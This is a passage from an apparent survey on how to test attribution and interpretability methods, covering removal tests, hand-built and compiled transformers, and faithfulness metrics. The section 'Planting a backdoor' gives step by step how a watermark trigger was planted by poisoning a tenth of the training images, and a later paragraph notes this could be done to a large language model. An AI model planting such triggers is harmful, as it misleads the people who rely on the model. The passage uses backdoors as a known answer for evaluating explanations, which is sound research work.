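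Some of the disagreement may come from how Zhang and colleagues measured the match with the ground truth. Their F1 score depends on the size of an explanation's scores as well as their order. Suppose four pixels matter equally, and an explanation gives them scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and all other pixels 0. Its ranking is perfect, so no explanation could do better on a deletion test. But its F1 score is only 0.49, which is below the 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues require. A removal test whose results differ from the F1 score may therefore still be right about the ranking.

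Another hand-built network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. An ordinary deletion test would fail here, because an image with 100 white pixels gives 10, and so does the same image with 30 of them removed. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted the tests to compare the output before and after each single-pixel change. For deletion and insertion, they counted how often the output changed. The correlations with the ground truth were 0.98 for deletion, 0.94 for insertion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. Since the output changes exactly when the pixel is white, the deletion and insertion tests count the correct pixels directly, and their near-perfect agreement with the ground truth mostly follows from this design.

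### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used backdoors to create a known answer:

1. Add a half-transparent watermark to a tenth of the training images and change their labels to a target class.
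2. Train a classifier on the mixture.
3. Explain why it assigns a watermarked test image to the target class.
4. Replace the top-ranked pixels with the same pixels from the clean copy of the image.
5. Check how often the classifier still chooses the target class, and what share of the trigger's pixels the explanation found.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier put every watermarked test image in the target class, while an ordinary classifier put 0.8% of them there. On clean images, the first classifier was 92.8% accurate and the ordinary one was 94.3% accurate.

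Step 4 is a removal test with an unusually good filler, because replacing the trigger with clean pixels leaves no grey patch. If the explanation covers the whole trigger, the result is a real photograph. Images with only part of the trigger removed may still be somewhat unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

Even with this filler, the test can fail to distinguish a good ranking from a random one. Yang and colleagues also tried invisible triggers spread over the whole image. They left ImageNet out of this experiment because replacing random pixels easily disabled the trigger there, so even a perfect ranking could have done little better than a random one.

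The two measures in step 5 can also disagree when the explanation is correct. If the classifier needs only half of the watermark, an explanation that marks just that half will find only 50% of the trigger's pixels, but removing them will disable the trigger. The 50% score is misleading in this case because not every pixel of the trigger matters.

Yang and colleagues rated existing benchmarks on whether they keep the model unchanged, keep the inputs familiar, have a verifiable answer and respond to small changes in the scores. Ordinary removal tests and ROAR each got 2 points out of 4, and their own benchmark got 3.5. These ratings are a useful summary of the objections to removal, but they don't show how often removal picks the wrong explanation. Yang and colleagues did not use their backdoored models to test ordinary removal scores. A researcher could do this by greying out the top-ranked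 pixels of the backdoored images and comparing the resulting ranking of methods with their ranking by how many trigger pixels they find.

### Transformers with a known circuit

To get a known answer for components inside a model, researchers can use Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer. The resulting circuit is known, but most of the weights are zero, unlike in a trained model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more ordinary small transformers to follow the compiled circuits. During training, they repeatedly replaced parts of the model with their activations on another input and applied two rules:

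- If a part belongs to the circuit, the output must change as it would in the original program.
- If it doesn't, the output must stay correct for the original input.

The second rule was necessary because, without it, parts outside the circuit often affected the output even though the models still passed the check on the circuit.

The finished models can be used to test replacement values. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output. Under zero ablation, some components outside it did too, so a ranking based on zero ablation would have overrated them. This may be because the training rules allow components outside the circuit to supply a constant signal, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues also consider that the circuits may not be entirely correct. Resample ablation separated components in the circuit from those outside it well, but this is weaker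 evidence in its favour because the training used the same kind of replacement.

### Spoiling a correct explanation

A test should also give lower scores to worse explanations. Zheng and colleagues checked this by adding noise to a heatmap, but they had to assume that the original heatmap was good. This assumption is unnecessary for a linear model, because each input's contribution is its value times its coefficient.

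Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, started from these exact contributions for a logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples with 24 features. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations, so that more and more of them belonged to the wrong example, and scored each version with three measures:

- The **ablation curve** tracks the model's performance as features are altered in ranked order. Its score fell steadily as the explanations got worse.
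- **PGI** measures how much the output changes when the top few features are altered. Its score did not change steadily in one direction.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations and removes nothing. It hardly changed until more than half of the explanations had been shuffled.

This favours the full curve over a single cutoff, but the two measures also differ in how they alter features. By default, PGI added only a little random noise to each feature, which left most of its information in place. PGI's failure is therefore weak evidence against tests that remove the top features. The check also covers only one artificial dataset and a model without interactions, where ranked removal should work best.

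### How far removal tests agree

Without a known answer, researchers can still check whether a test is consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone isn't enough. They compared four explanation methods and an edge detector on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. For each of 10,000 test images, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

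The best-performing method depended on the filler that replaced the removed pixels. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the gradient multiplied by the input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six methods also depended on the filler.

The ranking of the methods reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first. The edge detector was now among the best, and the gradient multiplied by the input was the worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, an edge detector gives low scores to areas of uniform colour, and painting over these removes little information. Second, some methods give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class, so this evidence is removed first. That should raise the classifier's confidence, but confidence was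 already above 99% for 59% of the images, so it could rise very little. On the images where confidence was at most 80%, the methods with negative scores did beat random order.

The tests' rankings of the explanation methods also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was at most 0.37 for the four explanation methods. Adding the edge detector raised the maximum to 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable value. Some of this variation may be real, since different methods can work better on different images. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, so a removal score may be adequate for comparing methods on average, but it may be a poor guide to which explanation of a single image to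 trust.

Part of the variation also comes from the images. For every method, the AOPC values for the two removal orders were positively correlated across images, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.77. The correlations would be negative if AOPC mainly reflected the quality of the explanation. They are probably positive because the classifier's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. The normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues is meant to correct for such differences between images.

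Barr and colleagues' results favour removal more than the low overall agreement between their three measures suggests. For neural networks, the two removal measures, the ablation curve and PGI, gave the same top three explanations in the same order on all five datasets. Only the measure that removes nothing gave a different result. The two removal measures disagreed further down the list, however, and PGI depended on its settings. On a collection of spam emails, the best of five sets of explanations according to PGI changed twice as the number of altered features increased. With random noise as the replacement, PGI ranked random explanations above one of the real ones.

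Two removal tests can also agree because they share a bias. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures and looking for the causes of any disagreement.

### Whether the results apply to large models

The main argument for using small built models is that they are an easy case. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny model with one task won't find it in a large language model with thousands. Likewise, researchers have little reason to trust a removal test such as zero ablation on a model whose circuit is unknown if it overrates useless components in the small models.

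Passing on models whose answer is known is much weaker evidence than failing. The training rules for the InterpBench models discourage backups, which are components that take over when another is removed, because a backup would keep the old answer when the program requires a new one. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and removing its main name mover heads had little effect. A removal test could therefore rank every component correctly in the InterpBench models and still miss the most important ones in an ordinarily trained model.

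Some direct evidence also suggests that results may not carry over. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create ground-truth heatmaps using very simple models, but found that the results did not predict what happened with more complex models and data. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention similar concerns that results on artificial benchmarks may not transfer to ordinarily trained transformers. They also note that on the indirect-object task, different combinations of search method and score found different sets of attention heads, and none recovered the whole known circuit. But researchers found that circuit by hand, so it may not be the true answer, which makes this failure harder to interpret than one on a built model.

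Even a failure on a built model needs checking, because the way the model was built may have caused it. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had unusually small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until they made no errors. The small gradients may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in an ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues designed their hand-built colour network to react to unfamiliar colours, so it shows that such reactions can mislead a removal test, but not how often they do so in trained networks.

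Planted cues and backdoors avoid some of these problems because they work in models that learn in the ordinary way. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in ImageNet classifiers as large as ResNet-101, which still classified 74.9% of clean images correctly. Researchers could in principle do the same to a large language model and keep its other abilities and any redundancy. But a planted trigger is a simple, local cue, so a removal test that works on it may still fail on behaviour that depends on many interacting parts.

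Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers, before explaining a real model, train similar models that must use a known feature and check that the explanation method finds it. Researchers could also use these models to choose the filler and the number of components to remove, keeping only settings under which the removal test scores the correct ranking above others.
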